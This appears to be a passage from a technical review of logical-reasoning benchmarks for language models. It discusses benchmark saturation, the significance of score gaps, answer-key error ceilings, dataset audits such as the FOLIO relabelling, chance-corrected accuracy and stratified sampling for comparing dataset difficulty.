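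Scores on ZebraLogic also show how much saturation depends on the models tested. The modular models in *Train Separately, Merge Together* score between 3% and 5%. Almost every puzzle is too hard for them, so the test is nearly useless for ranking them, as it would be if almost every puzzle were too easy.

The three frontier models seem to differ in logical ability. On the main set of new HyperLogic problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 51.8% and GLM-5.3 45.6%. Some of that gap may come from the length of the problems. GLM-5.3 reached its output limit without giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts, which partly explains its low score. Even so, the new test shows large differences in performance that don't appear at all on the three saturated tests.

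On FOLIO and DivLogicEval, by contrast, the three models score between 77.5% and 86%. They are within three points of each other on each test, which is less than one standard error of the difference. This is another case of stagnation, at least among these three models. For FOLIO, which tests whether models can judge if a conclusion follows from human-written premises, errors in the answer key probably explain part of the plateau.

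### Older tests of logical consistency

*LogiConBench* (2026) found that older tests of logical consistency, which is whether a set of statements can all be true together, are also saturated. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, both from 2025, scored above 95% on the older datasets in its comparison, including BeliefBank, which has 12,525 simple facts linked by two kinds of rule, and EntailmentBank, whose problems take about six steps on average. The comparison did not include BBH or LogicBench, so the result supports the finding that many logic tests are saturated but is not direct evidence about those two.

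The paper's new test suggests that these high scores depend partly on the type of question. In one task, the model must decide whether the true-or-false labels on up to five statements contradict each other. GPT-5 gets between 84% and 93% of these right, depending on the prompt and the number of statements. In another task, it must list every combination of labels without contradictions, and its lists are completely correct only about 34% of the time, even with the most helpful prompt. Both tasks use the same rules of logic, but the second requires a complete search.

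Some of the paper's figures may be unreliable. GPT-4o scores 33% on the checking task with two statements and no examples, although random guessing would score 50% because half the labels are "consistent" and half are not. The scoring program may have been unable to read the format of many of its answers. But such failures would lower scores, so they can't explain why GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast do so well on the older datasets.

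### LogicBench is neither saturated nor stagnant

LogicBench doesn't fit the pattern of the other tests. Its best score is 87.0%, and the best and worst of the three models are 9.5 points apart. To see whether luck in the selection of questions could produce this gap, take the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

√(0.870 × 0.130/200 + 0.775 × 0.225/200) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

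The gap is therefore 2.5 standard errors wide, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 17 points. That exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, but the threshold applies to a pair of models chosen in advance. Three models form three pairs, and picking the pair with the largest gap raises the risk of a false alarm. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% risk by three, which raises the threshold to 2.39 standard errors. The gap still exceeds it.

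The two smaller gaps don't reach even the ordinary significance threshold. GLM-5.3 is 6.0 points (1.6 standard errors) behind GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.5 points (0.9 standard errors) ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These LogicBench results therefore separate GPT-5.6 Sol from DeepSeek V4 Pro but don't show where GLM-5.3 ranks relative to either.

Because all the models answered the same questions, Miller's question-by-question method would probably give a smaller standard error. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro had different results on 40 of the 200 questions, the standard error would fall to 3.1 points. However, the full comparison covers seven tests and therefore 21 pairs. Correcting for all of them raises the threshold to about 3.0 standard errors, which the LogicBench results alone don't reach.

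Multi-LogiEval, which shares several authors with LogicBench, requires longer chains of inference. GPT-5.6 Sol again scores highest and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowest. On the two tests combined, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 84.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.3% over 400 questions, a gap of about 3.7 standard errors. The decision to combine the tests came after the results were known, which somewhat weakens this calculation, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

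It is less clear that the difference reflects reasoning ability. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so a model can lose points through formatting or by running out of space. About 64 questions in an evenly drawn sample of 200 would also be non-monotonic, with expected answers that depend on a convention about exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 26 questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 45, so either model could have made all its errors on those questions. In that case, the gap might only show which model follows the convention more closely. The table doesn't break down the totals by type of logic, so it can't rule this out.

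The new LogicBench scores look surprisingly low next to the older ones. GPT-4's multiple-choice results from January 2024 average 83.7% over the 25 patterns, and the graduate students' results average 86.8% over the same patterns. If the new comparison used multiple-choice questions, two of the three models from 2026 scored below GPT-4, and the best one matched the students. Small differences between these numbers mean little, because the prompts and samples differ and the students answered only 50 items. But the same kind of model now solves almost every ZebraLogic puzzle, and it would be strange if single-step inferences had remained so much harder.

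However, the table lists LogicBench as a single test, and what its scores mean depends on which version the questions came from. If they came from the multiple-choice version, a score of 87% is 83% of the way from chance to a perfect score. If they came from the yes/no version, it is only 62% of the way from the score for always answering "no" to a perfect score, and the comparison with GPT-4 and the students would no longer apply.

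The scores alone also can't show how much headroom LogicBench has left. If the answer key is right on all 26 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, a perfect solver could score 13 points higher. If the key is wrong or debatable on most of them, the model may already be close to the highest score anyone could get.

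## Wrong answer keys and the highest score a perfect solver could get

When the answer key is wrong on a question, a solver who answers correctly loses the point. A test's label-error ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could get given these errors. A model's headroom is the gap between its score and this ceiling, so subtracting the score from 100 overstates the headroom whenever the key has errors.

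### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of the questions. A model can earn points by answering the sound questions correctly, or by giving the same wrong answer as the key on the others. If a is its accuracy on the sound questions and w is the share of wrong keys that it matches, its observed score is

s = (1 − e)a + ew.

Suppose a yes/no test has e = 10%, and a model answers 98% of questions correctly whether or not the key is right. The model matches a wrong key only when it makes a mistake, so w is 2%. Its score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884, or 88.4%. A perfect solver would get 90%, so the model's headroom is 1.6 points, although its score is 11.6 points short of 100%.

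Ambiguous questions lower the highest possible score less than wrong answer keys do. If a question has two equally good readings and the key allows only one, a perfect solver will match the key about half the time. On a test with 10% of such questions and no other faults, a perfect solver would therefore score about 95%.

Wrong keys also make models look more alike. On the yes/no test with e = 10%, two models whose true accuracies differ by four points will score only 3.2 points apart, because the model that makes more mistakes scores higher on the questions with wrong keys.

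A model can score above the ceiling if it gives the same wrong answers as the key. With e = 10%, a score of 95% is possible only if the model matches at least half of the wrong keys. It may have memorised them, or its training data may contain the same mistakes. Matching wrong keys can also reverse a ranking. A model with 94% accuracy on sound questions that matches 60% of the wrong keys scores 90.6%, which beats the 88.4% of the more accurate model above. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a programming benchmark, cites earlier research in which larger models were better at reproducing systematic label errors that they had learned in training.

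Errors on this scale are not unusual. *BigO(Bench)* cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined tests of whether a sentence agrees with a source text. Experts reviewed labels that language models disagreed with, and the lower bounds on the error rate ranged from 3% to 15.8%. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee of 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was wrongly labeled as disagreeing with it.

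### An audit of fifteen popular tests

Developers often retire a test when scores reach 90–95% because they assume that most of the remaining errors are faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on samples from fifteen tests. They gave every question to several leading models and read each one where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and corrected the key when only the answer was wrong. For example, they removed a question from the school mathematics test GSM8K that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

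They then compared the average number of model errors before and after cleaning. These are the results for eight of the tests, including all three that come from BBH:

| Test | Questions checked | Faulty | Share of model errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
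| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |
| BBH object counting | 200 | 9 | 24% |
| BBH logical deduction | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| BBH navigation | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Faults in the test caused more than half of the errors on eight of the fourteen tests with comparable figures. Dismissing the last few errors as noise would therefore have been mostly right on SVAMP, but wrong on Winograd. One Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

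The GSM8K row also shows that models can still get credit for faulty questions. The table lists 27 of 300 questions as faulty, or 9% (the paper's introduction gives 5%), yet leading models had already scored above 95% on GSM8K. The average model made 10.1 errors before cleaning and 5.2 after, so it missed only about five of the 27 faulty questions and matched the original answer on the other 22 or so. Some models may have memorised those answers. But many flawed questions also have one reading that most people would choose, and a perfect solver would probably choose it too, so 1 − e is too low an estimate of the ceiling for a test like this.

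### What the audit says about BBH

In the three BBH tasks, Vendrow and colleagues found 9 faulty questions out of 600, or 1.5%. They attribute the low rate to the questions being generated by programs, which can also compute the answers. A perfect solver would therefore score at least 98.5% on these tasks. OpenAI's o1 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached that ceiling, making no errors on the remaining 591 questions. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one.

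Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 6.9% of BBH wrong overall. If it was almost perfect on these three tasks, it must have missed about 8% on the other twenty. Those include the tasks on sarcasm and film titles, where a person had to judge the correct answer because no program can compute it. Vendrow and colleagues audited only the cleanest part of BBH and checked none of these twenty tasks, which include the ones most likely to have errors in their answer keys.

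Wrong answer keys could make headroom look much larger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the key is wrong on 10% of the questions in a third of BBH and right everywhere else. The ceiling would then be 96.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headroom would be 3.6 points instead of 6.9.

### FOLIO's formulas and its answers

FOLIO, on which three frontier models scored between 84.5% and 86.0%, has had a more thorough audit. A solver must say whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown, and the dataset also translates every sentence into a logical formula. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked all 275 entries in the validation set, made up of 73 stories (sets of premises) and 202 conclusions. Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half the entries and then went over the other's half. They did not see answers from the models the team tested later.

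They found incorrect formulas in 117 entries, or 42.5%. Correcting them raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 points. Both figures are about translating English into formulas. A story of about six sentences counts as incorrect if a single formula in it is wrong, but a model that only answers "true", "false" or "unknown" doesn't have to match any formulas. *HyperLogic* repeats both figures in a passage about the difficulty of getting reliable answers, where a reader could easily mistake 42.5% for the error rate of FOLIO's answer key.

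The error rate that matters for such a model is much lower. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of the true/false/unknown labels, or 8.4%, so a perfect solver would score about 91.6% against the original labels. If the 200 questions in the frontier comparison have the same error rate, and the models never match a wrong label, their accuracy on correctly labelled questions is between 92% and 94%. Wrong labels would then explain a little over half of the roughly 15 points by which the models fall short of 100%.

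The rest may be real mistakes, but some could come from other faults. About 2% of the items depend on background knowledge that the premises don't state, and 49 of the 275 entries contain a sentence that can reasonably be read in more than one way. The reviewers initially disagreed in 9.1% of cases on whether the formulas were correct, and in 10.2% on whether the English was ambiguous.

*LINC* (2023) had earlier found fewer wrong labels. It ran FOLIO's formulas through an automatic theorem prover and found that 8 of 204 labels contradicted them. Such a check can't catch an error that the label and the formulas share, and it can flag a correct label when the formulas are wrong. When Brunello and colleagues ran the original formulas through a solver, 18% of the labels didn't match the solver's answers, mostly because of bad formulas.

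Their translation results also show how much a faulty key can understate the gap between models. With the original formulas as the key, Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9% and Qwen3-30B 47.5%, a gap of 3.4 points. With the corrected formulas, they scored 74.2% and 58.5%, a gap of 15.7 points. Some of the improvement in scores may have come from a slightly better question, since the models also received a corrected list of logical symbols to use.

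### Why a small model beats a frontier model on LogicBench

LogicBench doesn't appear to have had an outside audit, but an experiment in *LogicPro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect evidence about its answer key. The experiment compared several sets of training data for reasoning, including LogicBench's own training set of 12,908 yes/no questions, which were built in the same way as the test. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, scored 95.9% on LogicBench after training on a mixture that included this set, and 68.0% without it. The higher score is far above the 87.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in 2026.

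| Model | LogicBench | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B without LogicBench data | 68.0% | 52.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2-7B with LogicBench data | 95.9% | 67.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2-72B with LogicBench data | 97.0% | 87.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval share authors, and the Qwen models probably learned something about how this group writes questions and decides which conclusions follow. Better logic can't explain these results. On FOLIO, which has different authors, the small model gained nothing from the training and stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The larger Qwen2-72B beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval but was 24.5 points behind it on FOLIO.

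Part of what they learned may be a shortcut. In one LogicBench item, the premises are about Jane, water and sugar, and each of four yes/no questions asks whether at least one of two statements must be true. The answer is "yes" only for the pair "she will feel hydrated" and "she doesn't eat too much sugar". The other three questions use the same statements with "not" in different places. If other items of this type follow the same template, a model can learn which arrangement of negations means "yes" and ignore the story.

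The scores of the Qwen models and GPT-5.6 Sol are not strictly comparable. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge whether each answer agreed with the key, while *HyperLogic* graded strictly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered a sample of 200 questions, which gives its score a standard error of 2.4 points. The two studies may also have used different versions of the test. The Qwen models trained on yes/no questions and were probably tested on them too, while GPT-5.6 Sol may have answered multiple-choice questions. *LogicBench* also describes its training set as an expansion of the test set. If the training set includes the test stories, the Qwen models had already seen the answers.

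### Weak logic, unlearned conventions or bad keys

GPT-5.6 Sol could have lost its 13 points because of weak logic, unstated conventions, or errors in the answer key. Weak logic seems the least likely main cause, because the model got a perfect score on ZebraLogic's much longer puzzles.

Random errors in the key are also unlikely to explain most of the gap, because a model can't learn to predict them on questions it hasn't seen. If LogicBench's key were wrong at random on 13% of the questions, a model trained on other questions could hardly score above 87%. Qwen2-7B's score of 95.9% suggests that such errors affect at most about 4% of the questions, which is less than a third of the gap. This argument fails if the training data included the test stories, because the model could then have memorised the errors too.

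LogicBench's hand check also suggests that faulty items don't explain all 13 missing points. The check corrected missing premises or nearly identical options in at most about 19% of the multiple-choice items. For such faults to explain the whole gap, it would have had to miss at least two for every three it corrected.

Some flawed questions may remain in LogicBench. In one example from the paper, two people are supposed to disagree about where a car is, and the solver must conclude that it is in the driveway if John's evidence is more reliable than Sara's. But in the story GPT-3.5 wrote, John says the car is in the driveway and Sara says it is not in the garage, so both can be right. The expected conclusion is still reasonable, but the story lacks the conflict the question was meant to test.

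Conventions are the best-supported explanation. Unlike random errors, they are consistent, so a model can learn them from examples. The graduate students' multiple-choice results also fit. Their only low score was 62% on the non-monotonic questions, which depend on the convention about exceptions and make up 8 of the 25 patterns. A solver who matched that score and got everything else right would score 88% (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.62), close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87%.

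This match could be a coincidence. It applies only to the multiple-choice version, and on yes/no questions the students also missed about 15% in propositional logic. Stating the convention in the prompt and retesting GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 200 questions would settle much of the matter. If most of the 26 errors disappeared, they would have come from not knowing the convention rather than from faulty logic. The highest score a perfect solver could get also depends on whether the prompt states the convention.

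### How to estimate the ceiling

The easiest way to find wrong keys is to start with the questions that several strong models are all marked wrong on. If the models agree on a different answer, the key may be wrong, and if their answers vary, the question may be ambiguous. A yes/no test can't reveal ambiguity this way, because all models that miss a question give the same answer. This first step would be quick for the three models in the LogicBench comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol missed 26 of the 200 questions, so all three can have missed at most 26 in common.

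At least two experts should then answer these questions independently, given how often FOLIO's reviewers disagreed at first. They should not see the key or the models' answers, since a fluent explanation might persuade them. They need to know which conventions the test uses, and they should be able to mark a question as ambiguous.

However, wrong keys are concentrated among missed questions, so the error rate among those questions is a poor estimate of the rate for the whole test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows this for ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test built from images that an earlier model got wrong. In a sample of 598 images, two automated judges both rejected 23.2% of the labels. When the study also accepted the answer that both judges preferred, the best model's score rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

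An auditor therefore also needs a random sample of the questions on which the models' answers match the key. Suppose strong models disagree with the key on 80 of LogicBench's 500 multiple-choice questions, and experts find that the key is wrong on 40 of them. The experts also check a random 100 of the other 420 questions and find two wrong keys, which suggests about 8 among all 420. The estimated error rate is (40 + 8)/500, or just under 10%, so a perfect solver would score about 90%.

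Most of the uncertainty comes from the second group. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, so the ceiling could be between 86% and 92%. The experts would have to read more of the questions that nobody disputes to narrow this range.

Models can help decide which entries people should check first. Brunello and colleagues had a model label each of FOLIO's formalisations as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and simulated a reviewer who started with the uncertain and incorrect ones. The reviewer had to read 20% of the entries to bring the dataset to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% in random order. More than 97% of the entries the model labelled correct were correct. This reduces the work of correcting a dataset, but estimating the remaining error rate on a new dataset still requires checking a random sample of the entries the model accepted.

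### Does correcting the key inflate scores?

A common objection to such audits is that they favour the models. If auditors look only at questions where a model disagrees with the key, every correction turns an answer marked wrong into one marked right. Wrong keys that the model matches go unchecked, so it keeps those points.

If auditors correct the key only where one model disagrees with it, that model's new score is too high by ew, the share of all questions on which the model matches a wrong key. For the model that matched 60% of the wrong keys on a test with e = 10%, the excess is 6 points. The partial correction raises its score from 90.6% to 94.6%, but a full correction would lower it to 88.6%.

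*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document test, acknowledges this kind of bias. Its corrections come from questions where one system's confident answer differed from the key, and the paper says that only a uniform random audit could establish the overall error rate. On about 95 other questions, a capable system's answer differed from the key, but the auditors couldn't prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

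The bias shrinks when auditors use many models and apply each correction to all of them. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed a question if even one model disagreed with its key, and when they removed a question, models that had matched its key lost the points for it. They compared their results on 100 mathematics questions with those of MMLU-Redux, for which human experts had checked the questions by hand. The two audits differed on only one question, where the human expert was wrong, so at least on those questions, reviewing only disagreements missed almost no errors.

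School mathematics is a favourable case because its questions usually have one clear answer. *HyperLogic* had two models from different developers translate its long logic problems into code, and a human expert then reviewed the results. When the two translations gave the same answer, both still needed correction in 27.0% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in another 14.3%. LogicBench's questions are much shorter, so these problems are probably less common there. But its non-monotonic questions depend on an unstated convention, and several models could easily misread such a question and give the same wrong answer as the key.

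## Comparing the difficulty of datasets by testing samples of each

Researchers who publish a new reasoning dataset often want to show that it is harder than existing ones. They commonly draw a random sample of problems from each dataset, run the same language models (the reference models) on every sample, and call the dataset with the lowest average accuracy the hardest. This costs little and needs no human experts. But accuracy also depends on how easy the answers are to guess, which problems are sampled, and whether the answer keys are right, so the dataset with the lowest score may not have the hardest problems.

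### Eight datasets and four models from 2024

Jiang and colleagues used this procedure in 2024 for LogicPro, their collection of 540,000 problems for training language models. All come from 2,360 programming exercises on the website LeetCode. A language model wrote each word problem from an exercise and a specific input, and a program computed the answer. One problem asks in how many ways a person can climb 22 steps by taking one or two at a time (28,657). Another asks whether arithmetic on the numbers 9, 5, 8 and 2 can give 24 (yes, 9 + 5 + 8 + 2 = 24).

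Jiang and colleagues drew 5,000 problems from LogicPro and 5,000 from each of seven older datasets, and gave them to four open models of the time:

| Dataset | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicBench | 74.5% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% |
| RuleTaker | 73.0% | 78.3% | 69.0% | 80.6% | 75.2% |
| LogicNLI | 62.8% | 78.9% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 71.2% |
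| ProofWriter | 64.5% | 73.8% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CLUTRR | 46.3% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 83.8% | 67.3% |
| FLD | 54.1% | 69.1% | 51.5% | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| RuleBert | 53.6% | 54.1% | 47.8% | 65.5% | 55.2% |
| LogicPro | 39.3% | 46.3% | 41.2% | 55.0% | 45.5% |

In RuleTaker, ProofWriter and FLD, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. RuleBert uses the same task with rules that hold only with some probability, and in CLUTRR the model must work out how two people in a story are related. The sampled LogicBench questions must have come from its training set, because the yes/no test set has only 1,520 questions.

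All four models had their lowest accuracy on LogicPro, and Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the dataset is difficult. Those models are long out of date, but newer papers still use the same argument.

### Correcting for guesses

The datasets in the table have different answer formats, so a model that can't solve a problem has a different chance of getting it right by luck. Suppose a model can solve a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest, and its guesses are right with probability c. Its accuracy is then

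a = k + (1 − k)c.

Solving for k gives the formula for chance-corrected accuracy, (a − c)/(1 − c). An accuracy of 55% means the model can solve 55% of the problems if guessing never works, but only 10% on a true/false test.

RuleTaker's questions are true/false. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, made the two answers equally common and put the accuracy of random guessing at 50%. Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *RuleBert*, compute a probability for each statement but also treat the task as a choice between true and false. FLD has three answers (proved, disproved and unknown), and *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), which introduced it, gives 33.3% for guessing. If guessing never works on LogicPro, the averages become:

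| Dataset | Chance level | Average accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicBench | 50% | 77.5% | 55.0% |
| RuleTaker | 50% | 75.2% | 50.4% |
| LogicPro | 0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| FLD | 33.3% | 59.8% | 39.7% |
| RuleBert | 50% | 55.2% | 10.4% |

After correcting for chance, LogicPro is no longer the hardest dataset. Its true chance level is above zero, since the problem about making 24 has a yes/no answer, but a few such problems would make little difference. If a fifth of LogicPro's problems were yes/no questions, its corrected score would be about the same as FLD's. Almost four fifths would have to be yes/no questions to lower its score to RuleBert's.

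The correction depends on knowing each dataset's answer format. ProofWriter has versions with two and three possible answers, and its corrected score is 40% with two but 55% with three. CLUTRR has many possible answers, so even with a chance level as high as 10%, its corrected score would be 64%, making it easier than all five datasets in the second table. If LogicBench's training set has the same mix of answers as its yes/no test, always answering "no" would score 66%, and LogicBench's corrected score against that baseline is only 34%.

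The formula also assumes that a model guesses at random when it can't solve a problem, but many models favour one answer. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if all the conditions in a puzzle can hold together. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-4o was right on 81.1% of those with a solution and 18.9% of those without one. Its average was exactly 50%, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart and mostly answered that a solution exists. If four out of five puzzles in a sample had a solution, GPT-4o would score 69% by answering the same way, or 37% after a correction that assumes a chance level of 50%. Testers can avoid this error by including equal numbers of puzzles with each answer and reporting the accuracy for each.

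A model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. On FLD, GPT-4 gave the right answer 52.4% of the time (28.6% after correction), but only 12.8% of its responses had both the right answer and a correct proof. The correction therefore removed only about 60% of the gap between the two measures.

### Why RuleBert's score is so low

RuleBert's corrected score of about 10% suggests that it is by far the hardest dataset, but some of its questions may leave out necessary information. Under one of its rules, which has a confidence of only 0.1, two people who live together are married. Because the confidence is so low, if Anne lives with Mark, the expected answer to whether they are married is "false". But the English text of such a rule reads like an ordinary if-then statement, without the confidence, so a model that applies the rule as written will answer "true" and be marked wrong.

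A model trained on RuleBert can learn which rules are reliable. *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* (2023) found that RoBERTa, a small language model, mostly did better on the dataset when the questions left out the rules, apparently because it had learned their probabilities from the training examples. The four models in LogicPro's comparison were not trained on RuleBert for the experiment. Unless Jiang and colleagues added the rules' confidences to the prompt, the low score on RuleBert partly measures how often a sensible reading of a rule disagrees with the answer key.

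The other datasets also differ in how they label statements that the facts neither prove nor disprove. The right answer is "unknown" in FLD but "false" in RuleTaker. If the prompt leaves out this convention, either dataset can look harder than it is.

### Hard datasets that do not separate models

A dataset on which models score badly may still be poor at showing which of them is better. Jiang and colleagues tested two model families. In each, the larger model has about nine or ten times as many parameters as the smaller one, so one would expect it to reason better. The table shows how much higher the larger model scored. The last column shows roughly how many questions each model would have to answer for the observed gap between the two Qwen2 models to reach 1.96 standard errors, treating the questions as independent.

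| Dataset | Gain, Qwen2-7B to 72B | Gain, Llama3-8B to 70B | Questions needed (Qwen2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 25.7 points | 16.8 points | 30 |
| FLD | 15.0 points | 12.9 points | 80 |
| LogicPro | 7.0 points | 13.8 points | 380 |
| LogicBench | 2.8 points | 7.3 points | 1,800 |
| RuleBert | 0.5 points | 17.7 points | 76,000 |

CLUTRR needs far fewer questions than LogicPro to separate the two Qwen2 models, although average accuracy is 22 points higher on CLUTRR than on LogicPro. LogicBench has the highest average accuracy and separates the models poorly, but lack of headroom can't be the reason, because both models miss more than a fifth of the questions. The gap between them may be small because the remaining errors come from tasks that a larger model doesn't do much better, such as following an unstated convention.

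Correcting for chance doesn't affect any of this, because on a yes/no test it doubles both the gap between two models and the standard error of that gap.

Measured difficulty and discriminative power both depend on the choice of reference models. RuleBert barely distinguishes the two Qwen2 models but gives the largest gap of all eight datasets between the two Llama3 models. CLUTRR is the second-hardest dataset for Qwen2-7B and the easiest for Llama3-70B. Averaging over four models hides such reversals, and using four other models could change the order of the datasets.

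### Sampling error and uneven mixtures

With 5,000 independent questions per dataset, the standard error of a model's score is at most 0.7 points, so random selection of questions explains little of the differences between LogicPro and the other datasets. Many comparisons use much smaller samples. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses 130 questions from FOLIO and 200 each from ProntoQA and ProverQA. If a model scores around 70% on two datasets with 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so a gap would have to be at least about nine points to be statistically significant.

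Even 5,000 questions can provide much less information than their number suggests when many reuse the same exercises or rules. LogicPro's sample covers at most 2,360 different exercises. Saeed and colleagues released about 300,000 RuleBert examples that combine several rules, but these use only five different rules. Jiang and colleagues report that their RuleBert data contains 310,000 examples. If most of these are the multi-rule examples, their sample mainly measures how models perform on those five rules.

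The mix of easy and hard questions can matter more than sampling error. In RuleTaker's test set, Clark and colleagues included many questions that need no inference, because the answer is already among the facts, and far fewer that need long chains. They tested a RoBERTa model that had trained on questions with at most two steps:

| Steps needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
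| Questions | 6,299 | 4,434 | 2,915 | 2,396 | 2,134 | 2,003 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |

The model scored 83.9% on the whole test. It would have scored 74.9% if the test had contained equal numbers of questions of each length.

Stratified sampling controls this mix. The tester divides the dataset into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of questions from each. Let W be a stratum's share of the whole dataset, a the accuracy on it and n the number of questions drawn from it. The estimated accuracy on the whole dataset is the sum of Wa over all strata, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of W²a(1 − a)/n. For the RoBERTa model, 100 questions of each length would give a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for a simple random sample of 600. The stratified sample would also include 100 five-step questions instead of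 about 60.

To compare datasets fairly, testers can sample the same mix of proof lengths from each. In the paper that introduced FLD, small models trained to write proofs produced a correct answer and proof for 92.4% of RuleTaker's questions but only 66.4% of FLD's, where long proofs are more common. On a version of FLD with simpler wording and RuleTaker's mix of proof lengths, they reached 79.1%. The remaining gap probably comes from FLD's larger set of deduction rules. RuleTaker uses about two and FLD about ten, so by the paper's rough estimate a three-step proof can take 2³ = 8 forms in RuleTaker and 10³ = 1,000 in FLD.

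The strata can be difficulty levels within a task or groups of tasks with similar computational complexity. *Reasoning Core* (2026) generates problems with an adjustable difficulty setting and tests GPT-5 models on 200 problems per task at both a low and a high setting. *NPHardEval* (2023) has 900 problems with ten levels for each task, and also sorts the tasks by how quickly the work of solving them grows with problem size. Sorting by this growth rate is less useful for comparing individual problems, because a small problem of a hard type can be easier than a large problem of an easy type.

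*Learning from Less* (2026) instead defines the strata by model performance. It ran ten models on each problem, then built training sets with roughly equal parts easy, medium and hard problems. That works well for training data, but such samples can't show which of two datasets is harder. Because both samples would have the same mix, their average difficulty would be similar even if hard problems were common in one dataset and rare in the other. The tester would first have to weight each group by its real share of the dataset.

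Papers also use different parts of a dataset under the same name. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) tests only the five-step problems, the hardest part of ProntoQA, while the comparison with 200 ProntoQA questions draws them at random. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists LogicBench as a single dataset of 15,000 questions, about the combined size of its training set and both test versions. It rates LogicBench's saturation "high", but a rating for the whole collection may not apply to each part.

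### Answers that are too long, misgraded or wrongly keyed

A limit on answer length makes datasets with long solutions look harder. Jiang and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per answer when they tested models on benchmarks. If they used the same limit in this comparison, it would have affected LogicPro more than datasets with short proofs. That limit would be far too low for reasoning models. On the easiest third of the problems in *HyperLogic*, the median length of a correct answer ranges from 6,500 to 32,300 tokens across seven models, so each model would lose more than half of those correct answers.

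Grading errors can also affect datasets unequally when a language model is the judge, as Qwen2.5-72B was for Jiang and colleagues. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A model that gets 40% of one dataset and 80% of another right would then score 43% and 81%. When Wei and colleagues had people check their judge's verdicts on the reasoning in 100 answers, the judge was right 93% of the time.

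Errors in an answer key lower the score that even a perfect solver could get, so a faulty dataset can look harder than it is. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) found that around 1% of the labels were wrong in the version of RuleTaker with three answers. LogicPro's error rate is less certain. Programs computed its answers, but a language model wrote the problems, and an automatic check rejected 98,000 of the first 699,000 as unsolvable or meaningless. If a tenth of the remaining problems were also unsound, and models never matched the key on those, their average accuracy would rise from 45.5% on all problems to 51% on the sound ones, about the same as RuleTaker's corrected score.

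The risk is greater when a language model writes the answer key. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) compared several datasets by sampling 1,000 problems from each and measuring how often Qwen2.5-72B agreed with answers from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The models agreed on only 18.5% of the paper's own problems, the lowest rate in the comparison. But if GPT-OSS-120B answered 30% of those problems incorrectly and Qwen2.5-72B never gave the same wrong answer, Qwen's accuracy on the rest would be 26%.

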